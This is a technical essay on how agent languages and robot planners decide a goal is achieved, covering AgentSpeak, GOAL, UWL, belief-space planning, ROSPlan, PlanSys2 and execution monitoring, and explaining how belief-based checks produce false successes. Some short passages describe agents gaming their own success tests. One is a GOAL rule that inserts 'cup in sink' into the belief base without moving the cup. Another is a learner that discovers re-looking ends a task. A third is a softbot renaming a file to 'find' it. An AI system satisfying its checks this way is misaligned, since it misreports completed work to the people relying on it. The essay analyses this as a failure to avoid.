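*A Common Semantic Basis for BDI Languages* (Dennis, Farwer and colleagues) describes the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a common foundation for BDI languages that is meant to make their programs easier to verify. Gwendolen, a language built on AIL, inherits AIL's distinction between *perform* goals and *achieve* goals. The interpreter removes a perform goal as soon as it has selected a plan and queued the plan's steps. An achieve goal stays beneath those steps. When the steps are done, the interpreter returns to the goal and removes it if the agent now believes the goal's condition. Otherwise, it looks for a plan again.

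### A robot whose wheels slip

Hübner and colleagues wanted declarative goals in AgentSpeak without changing the language. They worked with Jason, an open-source interpreter for an extended version of it. Their example is a robot that has to reach a location, written l(X,Y), and may set off if its battery charge is above 20%:

```
+!l(X,Y) : bc(Charge) & Charge > 0.2 ← go(X,Y).
```

The programmer expects the robot to be at (X,Y) when the plan finishes, but no line checks this. Their solution is to add a test goal, marked with a question mark, which looks for a matching belief:

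```
+!l(X,Y) : bc(Charge) & Charge > 0.2 ← go(X,Y); ?l(X,Y).
```

This version, they write, "only succeeds if the goal is actually (believed to be) achieved". They generalise it into a rewriting rule called DG, for "declarative goal". The rule takes all the plans for a goal g, with contexts c₁ to cₙ and bodies p₁ to pₙ, and produces this program:

```
+!g : g ← true.
+!g : c₁ ← p₁; ?g.
...
+!g : cₙ ← pₙ; ?g.
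+g : true ← .dropGoal(g, true).
```

The first line makes the goal succeed at once if the agent already believes g. The middle lines add the test to each original plan. The last line ends the current plan with success as soon as g enters the belief base, so a robot that finds that it has reached its destination early does not have to finish the plan.

Suppose the robot starts at (0, 0) and has to reach (5, 0), with positions rounded to the nearest metre. Its wheels spin on the wet floor, and it stops at (3, 0). The go action ends and reports the drive complete when wheel sensors have counted five metres' worth of turns. The robot's belief about its location may come from ceiling beacons or from the wheel count itself, a method called odometry.

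| Source of the location belief | Belief after the drive | Plan with go only | Plan with go and ?l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling beacons | l(3, 0) | False success | Failure detected |
| Wheel odometry | l(5, 0) | False success | False success |

The plan with only `go` reports success in both cases. With the beacons, it reports success even though the robot's belief base places the robot two metres short of its goal, because the interpreter never checks the reported success against those beliefs.

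With the test added and the beacons working, `?l(5, 0)` matches no belief, so the plan fails. Under DG the robot gives up. Hübner and colleagues also describe a variant with one more plan, `-!g : true ← !g`, which retries the goal after a failure. The robot starts its second drive with a correct belief about its position, so it only has to cover the missing two metres. If the floor is still wet, the battery condition at least limits how many times the robot can set off.

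With odometry, the wheel count that ended the drive too early also supplies the belief that passes the test, so adding ?l(X,Y) gives the robot no new evidence. The first line of the DG program also means that if the owner notices the mistake and sends the robot to (5, 0) again, it reports success without moving.

AgentSpeak also allows plans for test goals, so a programmer could tell the robot to read a marker on the wall whenever ?l(X,Y) finds no matching belief. This would help a robot with no belief about its location, but the slipping robot already has a matching belief, so it would never read the marker.

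In CAN, the false belief can arise even without odometry. When an agent performs an action, the interpreter adds the action's expected effects to the belief base, so a go action described as leading to (5, 0) adds l(5, 0) wherever the robot ends up. Sardina and Padgham have the interpreter run one step of a plan, take in sensor reports, and then update the goals. A sensor report can therefore correct the belief before the goals are updated, but only if it arrives in the same cycle and explicitly denies l(5, 0). Under their rules, a report that the robot is at (3, 0) adds a second location without removing the first, so the goal still succeeds.

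### How one wrong reading can end a goal

Sardina and Padgham present constant checking as an advantage of CANPLAN2, because an agent should notice when somebody else has done its work. The last line of the DG program has the same purpose. But constant checking also gives the agent many more chances to be wrong.

Suppose a cup detector wrongly reports in(cup, sink) in 1% of cycles, the errors are independent, and the job takes 100 cycles. If the job has gone wrong, a plan that tests only at the end has a 1% chance of a false success. An agent that drops the goal as soon as it believes in(cup, sink) has a 63% chance of stopping too early. Real detectors tend to repeat their errors from one image to the next, so the true figure would differ, but checking more often still creates more opportunities for a false success.

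The mistake is also hard to undo. In GOAL, the interpreter deletes the goal, and if a later image removes the belief, the goal stays deleted unless the program adopts it again. Hübner and colleagues also offer a maintenance goal, which does recover because it starts a new attempt whenever the agent stops believing the condition. An engineer who wanted the cup to stay in the sink could use one. But the agent initially assumes that the condition is true, so if no sensor ever covers the sink, it will never make a first attempt.

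An agent can also drop a goal because it failed to observe something. Hübner and colleagues program a museum robot to clean up waste at (X,Y) for as long as it believes waste is there. When the belief waste(X,Y) disappears, the robot drops the goal and records a success, since there is nothing left to clean. But Jason can remove the belief just because the robot did not perceive the waste in the latest cycle. If a visitor steps between the camera and a paper cup, the robot may stop and record a success while the cup is still on the floor.

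The museum robot's patrol goal also ends in "success", although the robot never holds a belief called *patrol*. It wanders through the museum at night, and the goal succeeds when the belief *night* disappears. A reader of the robot's log would need to know which rule ended each goal before counting the successes.

### Do these agents aim at the world or at their own beliefs?

These agents' stopping rules suggest that their goal is only to believe that the cup is in the sink. Dennis and colleagues explain that AIL uses the same rule to remove an achieve goal and to answer a query, because both are finished when the agent believes the formula. On this view, "put the cup in the sink" and "find out whether the cup is in the sink" differ only in what the agent does if the belief is missing.

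Cohen and Levesque's logic can distinguish what a goal is about from when an agent drops it. If φ means that the cup is in the sink, CHOOSE(x, LATER φ) is a goal about the cup, and CHOOSE(x, LATER BEL(x, φ)) is a goal about the robot's own beliefs. If the cup is in the sink but the camera has broken, the first goal is satisfied and the second may not be. If the cup is on the table but the robot believes it is in the sink, only the second is satisfied. The definition of a persistent goal uses the first formula as the goal's content, and uses belief only as a condition for giving the goal up.

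In a program, it is less clear what makes the goal about the cup. A formula in GOAL's goal base doesn't mention belief, but the interpreter compares it only with the belief base. The programmer directs the robot towards the cup mostly by choosing which actions to provide. One example action in de Boer and colleagues is ins(φ), which inserts φ into the belief base. The rule "if in(cup, sink) is a goal, do ins(in(cup, sink))" is a legal GOAL program, and it deletes the goal without moving the cup. No sensible programmer would write this rule, but an agent that searches for its own ways to satisfy the test has no programmer to exclude it.

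The usual defence of belief-based tests is that no agent could use anything else. An agent can follow a rule such as "stop when the cup is really in the sink" only if it has a way to find out whether the cup is there, and whatever it finds out becomes one of its beliefs. De Boer and colleagues argue that an agent's beliefs are all the information it has for deciding whether to drop a goal. Likewise, a person leaving for work stops checking the front door because she believes it is locked, but nobody would conclude that she only wanted to believe it was locked.

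This seems to answer the charge that BDI agents have the wrong goals, but it doesn't show that they test their goals well. A person who believes she has locked her door will go back if a neighbour rings to say it is open, because she still wants it locked. A GOAL agent in her place would have deleted the goal once it believed the door was locked. The robot with beacons and the robot with odometry both tested a belief, but only the one with beacons detected that it was in the wrong place.

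Sardina and Padgham prove that a CANPLAN2 agent that starts out single-minded stays that way, where single-minded means that no active goal has a success or failure condition that follows from the belief base. The theorem only rules out goals that the agent currently believes to be true, although Sardina and Padgham interpret it as showing that the agent "will never desire goals that are currently true". An agent whose camera has missed the cup in the sink can keep looking for the cup without violating the theorem.

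The robot's test has to use its beliefs, but the programmer can choose which ones. If the two location readings have separate names, such as odom(X,Y) and beacon(X,Y), the plan can use odom to drive and end with ?beacon(X,Y). The slipping robot would then detect its failure even though its wheel count gives (5, 0). However, the test will also fail whenever the beacons are out of range, even if the robot is where it should be.

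## Goals stated as knowledge or probability

A belief base either contains in(cup, sink) or does not, however weak the evidence for it. Some planners make the agent's knowledge part of the goal. Such a goal can require a robot to find out where the cup is, or to be at least 95% sure that the cup is in the sink.

### Finding out without interfering

Suppose the owner asks from the next room whether her cup is in the sink. A planner that treats the question as the ordinary goal in(cup, sink) can put the cup there and answer yes. The answer is true by the time she hears it, but she wanted to know whether the cup was in the sink when she asked.

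Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994), in *Building Softbots for UNIX*, had to deal with this problem in Rodney, a program that carried out tasks on a UNIX computer by issuing commands. Rodney could not know every file name in advance, so many of its actions only gathered information. It planned in a language called UWL, which Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues (1992) had introduced in *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information*. In UWL a condition can be true, false or unknown. An action's *cause* effects change the world, while its *observe* effects change only what the program knows. Each goal also carries an annotation:

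- **satisfy(P)** lets the planner use any means, so it can make P true or observe that P is true already.
- **find-out(P)** asks the planner to determine whether P is true without changing P.
- **hands-off(P)** forbids the planner to change P at all.

Suppose a user asks Rodney to find the file named core-dump. Without the find-out annotation, Rodney could rename the user's file paper.tex to core-dump and report that it had found the file. If the next step were to delete core-dump, Rodney would delete the paper. With find-out, Rodney normally relies on observe effects alone, so it has to list directories until it finds the file. A kitchen robot told to "throw away the cup that's in the sink" could make the same mistake by putting its owner's favourite cup there first.

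One action can need both the "find out" and "satisfy" annotations. Before Rodney counts the words in a file, it must find out the file's name and directory, but it only has to satisfy the condition that the file is readable. It may therefore change the file's permissions but may not rename it.

Golden and Weld (1996), in *Representing Sensing Actions*, added a reference to time. As Golden explains in *Leap Before You Look*, the goal initially(P) requires the agent to know, by the time it finishes, whether P was true when it received the goal. An action that changes P can't achieve this, because it only obscures the original value. Once the agent has determined that value, however, it may change P. This allows goals such as "find the file named paper.tex and rename it kr.tex", where renaming the file destroys the property used to identify it. It also allows "tidiness" goals, in which a robot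 may move a cup to wipe the counter as long as it puts the cup back.

Golden and Weld also objected to a common rule that an agent must know in advance that an action will have the desired result. Under this rule, an agent could never find out whether a safe's combination is 31-24-15 by dialling it, because it would need to know the combination before it dialled. Golden's planner, PUCCINI, can act on an assumption if an observation later confirms it. Making the assumption true afterwards isn't enough, because that doesn't show whether it was true when the agent acted. The planner also can't count the goal satisfy(P) as achieved until the agent knows P.

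*Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) addresses the closed-world assumption, under which a cup hidden behind a cereal box counts as absent. Its planner, XII, treats a missing fact as unknown unless a second database records that the agent has complete information on the subject. Once `ls -a` has listed a directory, for example, XII can conclude that any unlisted file is absent. A kitchen robot could draw the same conclusion about cups on a table once it had seen the whole table. The conclusion would no longer hold if somebody put down another cup, but XII assumes that nobody else changes anything. The softbot that used XII relaxed this assumption by giving its beliefs expiry times.

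These planners distinguish what the agent knows from what it doesn't, but they treat that knowledge as correct. Doing so was reasonable for directory listings, and Etzioni and colleagues chose to work with software partly to avoid noisy sensors. A robot with a camera needs a way to represent evidence that might be wrong.

### A probability inside the goal

In belief-space planning, the planner works with belief states, which are probability distributions over possible states of the world. A goal describes a set of acceptable belief states. *Unifying Perception, Estimation and Action for Mobile Manipulation via Belief Space Planning*, by Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, gives the example "With probability greater than 0.95, the cup is in the cupboard", written as PrIn(cup, cupboard, 0.95). The kitchen robot's goal becomes PrIn(cup, sink, 0.95).

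To test such a goal, the software shifts copies of the cup from its estimated position to the edge of the likely range in every direction. The test passes if all the copies fit inside the region. Suppose the robot estimates that the cup is two centimetres inside the rim, with a standard deviation of three centimetres. A copy shifted about five centimetres towards the rim sticks out, so the test fails. A test that used only the estimated position would pass, even though the probability that the cup is inside is only about 75% if the errors follow a normal distribution.

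Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, in *Domain and Plan Representation for Task and Motion Planning in Uncertain Domains*, define two kinds of knowledge goal:

K(φ = v) ≡ Pr(φ = v) > 1 − ε

KV(φ) ≡ ∃v. K(φ = v)

K(φ = v) means that the robot is nearly certain, with at most ε doubt, that φ has the value v. KV(φ) means that it is nearly certain of φ's value, whatever that value is. "Know that the cup is in the sink" is a K goal, and "know where the cup is" is a KV goal. A KV goal is useful before a grasp, when the robot needs to know the cup's position but any position will do.

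Looking is an action in this scheme, with preconditions and effects like any other. In the mobile-manipulation planner, the robot can look at an object if it is standing in roughly the right place and knows of nothing that blocks the view. If it knows that a box is in the way, the planner adds steps to move the box. Looking narrows the distribution over the object's position. It can confirm that a cup is at a desired position only if the robot's best estimate is already close to that position. Otherwise, the planner must use a placing action.

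### Planning backwards from 0.95

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez build plans by regression, working backwards from the goal. The planner picks an action that could achieve the goal and replaces the goal with the conditions that must hold before that action. It repeats this until the robot's current belief state meets the remaining conditions.

Suppose the robot has a detector for in(cup, sink) that fires 90% of the time when the cup is in the sink and 20% of the time when it isn't. When the robot tries to put the cup in the sink, it succeeds half the time. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A positive reading multiplies the odds that the cup is in the sink by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

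1. The goal is a probability above 0.95, which means odds above 19.
2. The planner makes the last action a look with a positive reading. Before that look, the odds must be above 19/4.5 ≈ 4.2, a probability of about 0.81. Placing the cup gives only 0.5, so one look isn't enough.
3. The planner adds an earlier look. Before this one, the odds must be above 4.2/4.5 ≈ 0.94, a probability of about 0.48.
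4. Placing the cup gives a probability of 0.5, which is enough. The planner puts the placing action before the two looks and takes on its preconditions, that the robot is at the sink and holding the cup.
5. Moving to the sink and picking up the cup achieve those preconditions, and the robot can start on them now.

In order of execution, the plan is to pick up the cup, move to the sink, place the cup, and look twice. It relies on both looks giving positive readings, which the robot cannot guarantee. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez let the planner choose the outcome it needs but assign higher costs to less likely outcomes. An action with cost c that has the desired outcome with probability p has a cost of c/p in the plan. If a look has a cost of 1, the first look here has a planning cost of about 1.8, because the chance of a positive reading is 0.55, and the second has a planning cost of about 1.3.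 If a reading is negative, the robot updates its belief and makes a new plan.

In their example, a robot has to silence an alarm. It believes the alarm is in room C with probability 0.8 and in room A with probability 0.2. Finding the alarm costs 1/0.8 = 1.25 in the plan for room C and 1/0.2 = 5 in the plan for room A, so the robot tries room C first. When it finds no alarm there, it updates its belief and plans again for room A.

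For positions, which vary continuously, they derive a formula. Let θ be the required probability, after a look, that the true position is within a distance δ of the best estimate. If the camera's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability required before the look is:

θ_before = erf(√(erf⁻¹(θ)² − δ²/(2σ²)))

Here erf is the error function, which converts a distance measured in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose the robot must know the cup's position to within 2 cm with probability 0.95, and each camera reading has a standard deviation of 2 cm. The formula gives a required prior probability of 0.91 with one look left, 0.83 with two, and 0.64 with three. With four looks left, the quantity under the square root is negative, which means that four looks are enough even if the robot starts with no knowledge of the position. This agrees with the rule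 that averaging four independent readings halves the standard deviation, here from 2 cm to 1 cm.

The threshold doesn't always have to be high. In the alarm example, the robot must locate a door before driving through it, and the planner accepts a 0.5 probability that it has the location right, so about half the attempts will fail. A failed attempt does little harm, and the robot learns something from it about where the door is. By contrast, a robot that stops too early learns nothing more.

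### What repeated readings are worth

When the robot carries out the plan, it updates its belief after each reading. If it starts at 0.5 and gets n positive readings with independent errors, Bayes' rule gives:

P(in(cup, sink)) = 0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ)

Independence here means that one wrong reading from the detector does not make the next more likely to be wrong. At the opposite extreme, the detector gives the same answer every time it looks at the same scene, so if one reading is wrong, they all are.

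| Positive readings | Probability if errors are independent | Probability if all readings share one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

With two readings the probability is 0.953, just over the threshold, so the robot stops. But if both readings came from the same camera position, a reflection on the steel that fooled the detector once would fool it again, so the true probability is still 0.82. The robot will then be wrong about 18% of the times it stops, instead of 5%. More images from that position would raise the computed probability above 0.99 without making the robot any more reliable.

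An agent usually has to do something different to get new evidence. Takahashi, Lanighan and Grupen, in *Hybrid Task Planning Grounded in Belief*, built a robot that copies a small stack of cubes with numbered faces. To tell apart cubes that look the same from one side, the robot can drive around a cube, flip it, lift it or push it. The software passes a symbol to the planner only when the symbol's probability exceeds 0.9. In one run the robot recognised a feature shared by all three cubes at 423 seconds, but did not establish which cube had the face for the top of the stack until 759 seconds. Takahashi and colleagues point out that if the robot had accepted the most likely interpretation after the first action, it would have planned a stack with only one block.

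The robot identified the cubes and found a plan in eight of ten preliminary runs, and the other two failed because actions went wrong. Ten runs are too few to show whether symbols accepted at a probability of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. The set-up does reduce shared errors, because flipping a cube reveals faces that repeated pictures from the front would never show.

### What the threshold guarantees

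If the starting probability and the sensor model are correct, the robot's computed probability is correct on average. Of the times it stops with a probability of at least 0.95, at most 5% will be false successes. This holds whenever the robot chooses to stop, as long as it counts every reading, including negative ones.

A probability threshold limits the risk that an agent will stop wrongly, even if it checks constantly. With the kitchen detector, one negative reading lowers the robot's probability that the cup is in the sink from 0.5 to 0.11, and a positive reading then raises it only to 0.36. If the cup has missed the sink, the chance that the robot will ever reach 0.95 is at most 1 in 19, however long it keeps looking.

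The guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot fails to recognize that it has succeeded. A single negative reading may make it take a correctly placed cup out of the sink and try again. The guarantee also applies only to the condition in the goal. If the goal sets a separate threshold of 0.95 for each of several conditions, the probability that all of them are true can be much lower. A designer who wants 95% for the whole job has to apply the threshold to the conjunction of the conditions.

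The probability a robot computes does not account for some errors. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez represent uncertainty about where an object is, and assume that other methods can deal with objects the detector has misidentified. If the robot has mistaken a bowl for the cup, it may compute a 99% probability for the bowl's position and report it as the cup's. Similarly, if the detector has learned the wrong concept, the 99% applies to whatever property it has learned. In the door-search example, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez argue that the robot will eventually find the right place, but only "if the state estimation is exact".

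The 90% and 20% usually come from tests on labelled images, which measure the detector only in the kitchens they show. In a kitchen with different light or cups, nobody has checked how often the agent is right when its belief reaches the goal's 0.95.

### Why looking should not raise confidence on average

A goal about the robot's own probability seems to allow a shortcut, in which the robot keeps looking until that probability is high enough instead of moving the cup.

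Correct updating rules this out. At a probability of 0.5, the kitchen detector has a 55% chance of firing, which would raise the probability to 0.82, and a 45% chance of not firing, which would lower it to 0.11. The average is 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.11 = 0.5, the robot's starting probability. The same holds for any sensor and starting probability, because the possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely they are, always average out to the current one. Looking can make the robot more certain either way, but it can't raise the expected probability that the cup is in the sink. To do that, the robot has to do something that makes the cup more likely to be there.

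This holds even though the planner tends to choose convenient outcomes. A plan may assume a positive reading, but the robot updates its belief using the reading it gets.

A wrong sensor model can make the robot more confident on average even though the cup has not moved. Suppose the detector fires in 60% of the cases when the cup is not in the sink, but the robot assumes 20%. If the true probability that the cup is in the sink is 0.5, and the robot starts with that estimate, the detector fires 75% of the time. The robot's average probability after one look rises to 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.11 ≈ 0.64.

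Shared errors have a more predictable effect. After one positive reading, a robot that treats its readings as independent expects the next look to leave its probability at 0.82 on average. If the camera and the scene haven't changed, the detector will give another positive reading and raise the probability to 0.95. The robot's planner can't exploit this deliberately, because it uses the same wrong model. But an agent that learns by trial and error which actions end a task could discover that looking again works, and would then have a reason to do that instead of fixing the cup.

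### True, false and unknown

Using probabilities requires building a sensor model for every predicate. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) replaces probabilities with three values, known true, known false and unknown, and uses a vision-language model to choose between them. Its system, BKLVA, stores two yes-no facts for each predicate P, one meaning "known to be true" and the other "known to be false". If neither holds, P is unknown. This encoding lets BKLVA use Fast Downward, a standard planner that does not represent uncertainty.

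The planner treats an observation as two actions, one for each possible result. Looking into a drawer, for example, becomes "look and find it empty" and "look and find it not empty". The planner picks whichever suits the goal, and if the robot finds the opposite, it plans again. Both actions require that the robot not yet know the result, which stops it from opening drawers whose contents it already knows.

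On Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robot, the model GPT-4o uses images from six cameras to answer whether a condition is known to be true and, separately, whether it is known to be false. The prompt tells it to answer yes or no, never "unknown", and to say no if it can't tell. If both answers are no, the condition remains unknown. The loop ends when the known facts satisfy the goal.

Zhao and colleagues tested the system in an artificial environment made of real photographs, with ten runs per task. They compared it with a planner that acted at random and three methods in which a language or vision-language model chose the actions. The efficiency score combines success with plan length and has a maximum of 1.

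| Task | Success, BKLVA | Success, best alternative | Efficiency, BKLVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move cups that are in plain view | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Find and remove objects in a drawer | 80% | 10% | 0.32 |
| Weigh sealed boxes and discard empty ones | 70% | 0% | 0.46 |

The gap on the tasks with hidden information is large even for ten runs. But BKLVA also had a symbolic planner and the alternatives did not, so it is unclear how much the third truth value contributed. Zhao and colleagues only demonstrated BKLVA on the real robot, Spot, which looked into three cups from above to find the empty ones.

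The success rates are based on the actual state of the environment, so a run in which the robot wrongly believes it has finished does not count as a success. But the planning model assumes that perception is perfectly accurate. Once a condition becomes known, it never goes back to unknown. A later image can change it from true to false, but the planner will not schedule another look, because it can only do so when the condition is unknown. If a mistaken value makes the goal appear complete, the loop ends before a later image can correct it.

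With the kitchen detector, this means stopping after one positive reading, at a probability of 0.82. The third value protects the robot when the vision-language model answers that it can't tell, as with a closed drawer, but not when the model gives a confident wrong answer. The prompt for an empty container could lead to such an answer, because it gives "you see only a single color inside" as an example of a reason to believe that the container is empty. A white cup full of milk also fits that description when seen from above.

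## How robots check that their actions worked

When the kitchen robot opens its gripper over the basin, its software has to update its stored facts. It can take the changes from the action's listed effects (assumed effects) or from a sensor (observed effects). Execution monitoring compares an action's expected results with what the robot observes, so it needs observed effects. If the software records the expected results without checking a sensor, it has nothing to compare them with.

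### Effects that the software assumes

Many research robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common software framework. ROSPlan connects PDDL planners to the first version of ROS, and PlanSys2 connects them to the second. ROSPlan's *Tutorial 10 Action Interface* lists what the standard interface does when the robot carries out an action:

1. It writes the action's "at start" effects to the knowledge base, where ROSPlan keeps its facts.
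2. It runs the programmer's code for the action.
3. If the code returns "true", it writes the "at end" effects and reports the action as achieved.
4. If the code returns "false", it reports a failure.

The tutorial's example is an undocking action with placeholder code that prints a message and returns "true". Nothing moves, but in the log, ROSPlan replaces "docked" with "undocked" in its knowledge base and starts the next action. On a real robot, the stored fact would also depend on what the programmer's code tests before it returns "true". Code for placing a cup might test whether the gripper has opened, but the gripper can open even when the cup lands in the wrong place.

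A reported failure can also leave the record wrong. Step 1 removes "docked" before the robot has moved, and step 4 doesn't put it back, so the record shows a robot that fails to undock as neither docked nor undocked. PlanSys2 4.0.0, dated October 2026 in ROS Index, the public directory of ROS software, addresses a similar problem by reversing the "at start" effects of actions that never end.

In PlanSys2, a component called the Executor runs the plan and applies the effects of its actions by updating another component, the Problem Expert. According to the PlanSys2 design documentation, the Problem Expert stores the current facts and checks whether they satisfy the goal. The goal test therefore uses the same store that receives the assumed effects.

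*Optimized Execution of PDDL Plans using Behavior Trees* (Martín, Morelli and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that plans to go from the bedroom to the living room and then to the kitchen. The Executor checks each action's requirements, so before the second move it checks that the robot is in the living room. But it takes that fact from the first move's reported success. If the robot gets stuck in the bedroom doorway and its driving code still returns success for both moves, the check passes, the Executor records that the robot is in the kitchen, and the goal test is satisfied.

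PlanSys2 can also stop an action that takes too long. If the plan allows 1,000 seconds and the programmer permits a 20% overrun, the Executor halts the action after 1,200 seconds. This time limit is off by default, and it can't detect an action that finishes on time with the wrong result, such as a cup put in the wrong place.

Programmers can still use sensors. Martín and colleagues write that a service robot's world "must be continuously perceived", because it changes independently of the plan, and PlanSys2 lets any other program add or remove facts. ROSPlan advises programmers to write their own interface when a fact should come from sensing, such as the robot's position. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* notes that users must bypass PlanSys2's automatic updates if actions can have more than one outcome. Most gripper actions are of this kind. Programmers must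 add the sensing and bypass the updates themselves, and the software runs even if they don't.

In *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* (2008), Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty criticised robot architectures that focus on recovering from failures and assume that each action will "detect any possible failure in some unspecified manner".

### Comparing the plan with a stored model

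Shakey, a wheeled robot built at the Stanford Research Institute between 1966 and 1972, already had a program for monitoring its plans. STRIPS made the plans and PLANEX carried them out. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson explained in 1972 how PLANEX stores a plan in a triangular table that records which step supplies each fact and which later step needs it. From this table PLANEX obtains a *kernel* for each step, which is the set of facts that must be true for the rest of the plan to reach the goal. The kitchen robot's plan would have these kernels:

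| Kernel | Facts required | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | in(cup, sink) | Stop |
| 3 | holding(cup), at(robot, sink) | Place the cup |
| 2 | holding(cup), at(robot, table) | Move to the sink |
| 1 | on(cup, table), at(robot, table), empty(gripper) | Pick up the cup |

After every action, PLANEX finds the highest kernel whose facts are all true and takes the step beside it. This lets the robot handle some unexpected events without special instructions. If the owner puts the cup in the sink herself, kernel 4 is true and the robot stops. If the cup slips back onto the table during the grasp, kernel 1 is true and the robot picks it up again.

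PLANEX compares the kernels with Shakey's stored model, so it can respond only to events that have changed the model. Shakey had a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors to update it. If the kitchen robot drops the cup and no sensor registers the fall, holding(cup) stays in the model and PLANEX selects kernel 2. The robot then drives to the sink and opens an empty gripper. If its software assumes that the placing action worked, kernel 4 becomes true and the robot stops.

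James Firby's reactive action packages, introduced in 1987, give each task an explicit success test and several methods, such as lifting a cup by its handle or by its rim. When a method finishes, the interpreter runs the test and can choose another method if the test fails. An ordinary AgentSpeak plan, by contrast, counts as successful once it reaches its end. Firby's interpreter runs the test on the robot's memory, though, so the test may use an old or assumed fact unless the method or some other process makes the robot look at the cup.

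*Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs*, by De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski, describes monitoring as a search for discrepancies between "physical reality" and the robot's "mental reality". The monitor runs after each action or test in a program. If somebody has interfered, it simulates the rest of the program from the new state. If the program would still reach its goal, the robot continues. Otherwise, the monitor finds the shortest sequence of extra actions that would let the program finish and inserts it before the remaining steps.

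In one example, a robot builds a tower of lettered blocks that spells "Rome". An intruder covers some of the blocks, but the monitor does nothing because enough spare letters remain. Once the intruder has covered all three blocks marked "o", the monitor has the robot move one obstructing block to the table and then continue. Simulating the rest of the program is a good way to tell which changes can be ignored. Kvarnström and colleagues later criticised monitors that react to every difference between the predicted and the sensed state, because some differences don't matter.

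The blocks example uses no sensor, because a person types the intruder's moves into a simulation. The theory assumes that outside actions cause all discrepancies and that the robot observes every such action. In a footnote, De Giacomo and colleagues concede that this "seems dubious in practice", because a robot might see that a sandwich has gone but not see the dog eat it. They suggest that the robot compare the facts it senses with those it expects, and invent an action to explain each difference. This could also cover a block that slips from the robot's own gripper, if the robot correctly senses where the block is.

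The recovery procedure can also miss a success because it doesn't recognise outside help. If interference completes the tower in a way the remaining program cannot continue from, the robot may rearrange blocks that were already in their goal positions.

### Choosing what to look at

A robot with several sensors has to decide which of them could confirm an action. In 1986 Richard Doyle, David Atkinson and Rajkumar Doshi, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, described a program that chooses the sensors before the robot starts. It goes through a plan, inserts requests for sensor readings, and works out what the readings should be if the actions succeed. For the kitchen robot, it might insert a request after the grasp to measure the force on the fingers and the gap between them. If the grasp succeeded, the readings should show some resistance and a gap as wide as the cup's wall.

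This is evidence about the grasp from a different sensor than the camera that found the cup. But a bowl with a wall of the same thickness would produce the same two readings. The expected values also come from the robot's model, so if the model has the wrong thickness for the cup, a good grasp will look like a failure.

Abdelbaki Bouguerra, Lars Karlsson and Alessandro Saffiotti extended the check to facts that aren't in the plan. The description of the action "enter the kitchen" includes only one result, that the robot will be in the kitchen. From general knowledge about houses, the robot can infer that a kitchen should contain a stove and look for one with its camera. If its wheels have slipped and it has entered the bedroom, the position it calculates from its wheel turns will still be in the kitchen, but the camera image will show a bed.

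Seeing a stove supports the belief that the robot is in a kitchen more strongly than failing to see one counts against it, because the stove may be behind the robot, the object recogniser may miss it, and some kitchens have none. A probabilistic version of the method allows for uncertainty in sensing and in the effects of actions. Even this version checks only the type of room, so in a house with two kitchens it can't show that the robot has entered the one its owner meant.

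### How long an effect has to last

An action can succeed for a moment and then fail. The cup may touch the bottom of the basin, tip over and roll out, and a robot that checks at the wrong instant will record a success. Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz (2009), in *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems*, wrote checks that cover a period of time. They worked with unmanned Yamaha helicopters, 3.6 metres long, that were to deliver supplies after a disaster by picking up boxes with an electromagnet. Their check for picking up a box is:

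◇[0, 5000] □[0, 1000] attached(uav, box)

The symbol ◇ means "at some point in this interval" and □ means "throughout this interval", with times in milliseconds. The box must be attached within five seconds and then stay attached for at least one second. Without the second condition, the check would pass if the magnet touched the box briefly and then lost it.

Doherty and colleagues can also generate checks from the action descriptions that the planner uses. One kind requires an effect to occur during the action, which the rolling cup would satisfy. A stricter kind requires the effect to be true when the action ends. A third kind covers the time between two actions. For example, when the helicopter attaches a box, flies for several minutes and then detaches it, the monitor requires the box to stay attached for the whole flight. A system that checked only the requirements of each action would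 not discover a dropped box until the helicopter arrived.

The planner of Kvarnström and colleagues also distinguishes between boxes that are correctly placed on a carrier, those that are definitely not on it, and those that are possibly misplaced, based on each box's coordinates, its approximate size and a safety distance. The helicopter must not lift a carrier while any box is possibly misplaced. A kitchen robot could treat a cup on the rim of the sink the same way and keep working until it had moved the cup.

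The monitor evaluates its formulas on states that other software builds from sensor data. The helicopters' sensors included a GPS receiver, a barometric altitude sensor and cameras. Doherty and colleagues point out that a rule that the helicopter's speed must stay below a limit is in practice a rule about its sensed speed, so one bad reading would violate it. They therefore let the sensed speed exceed the limit briefly before the monitor signals a failure. They were especially concerned about persistent false alarms, which could stall a helicopter's mission. This tolerance also makes the monitor slower to detect real failures.

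A required duration protects against brief errors only. If the sensor is stuck on "attached", the check passes even when the magnet holds nothing.

The published tests mostly measured speed. The helicopter's 1.4 GHz processor could evaluate about 2,500 formulas of one common type every 100 milliseconds, even in the worst case, which was far more than a mission needed. Kvarnström and colleagues report that the monitor caught a variety of failures, but not how many it missed or how often it raised a false alarm. The winch and magnet were still under development, so the researchers tested box handling in simulation, with the real flight software.

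### Retrying with an imperfect check

Many robots try again when a check returns no, and stop at the first yes. Suppose each attempt to put the cup in the sink works with probability *s*. After a failed attempt, the check wrongly returns yes with probability *a*, the false-success rate. After a successful attempt, it wrongly returns no with probability *b*, the missed-success rate.

An attempt can produce a yes in two ways. It can work and pass the check, with probability s(1 − b), or fail and pass anyway, with probability (1 − s)a. The chance that a declared success is real is therefore:

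P(real | declared) = s(1 − b) / (s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a)

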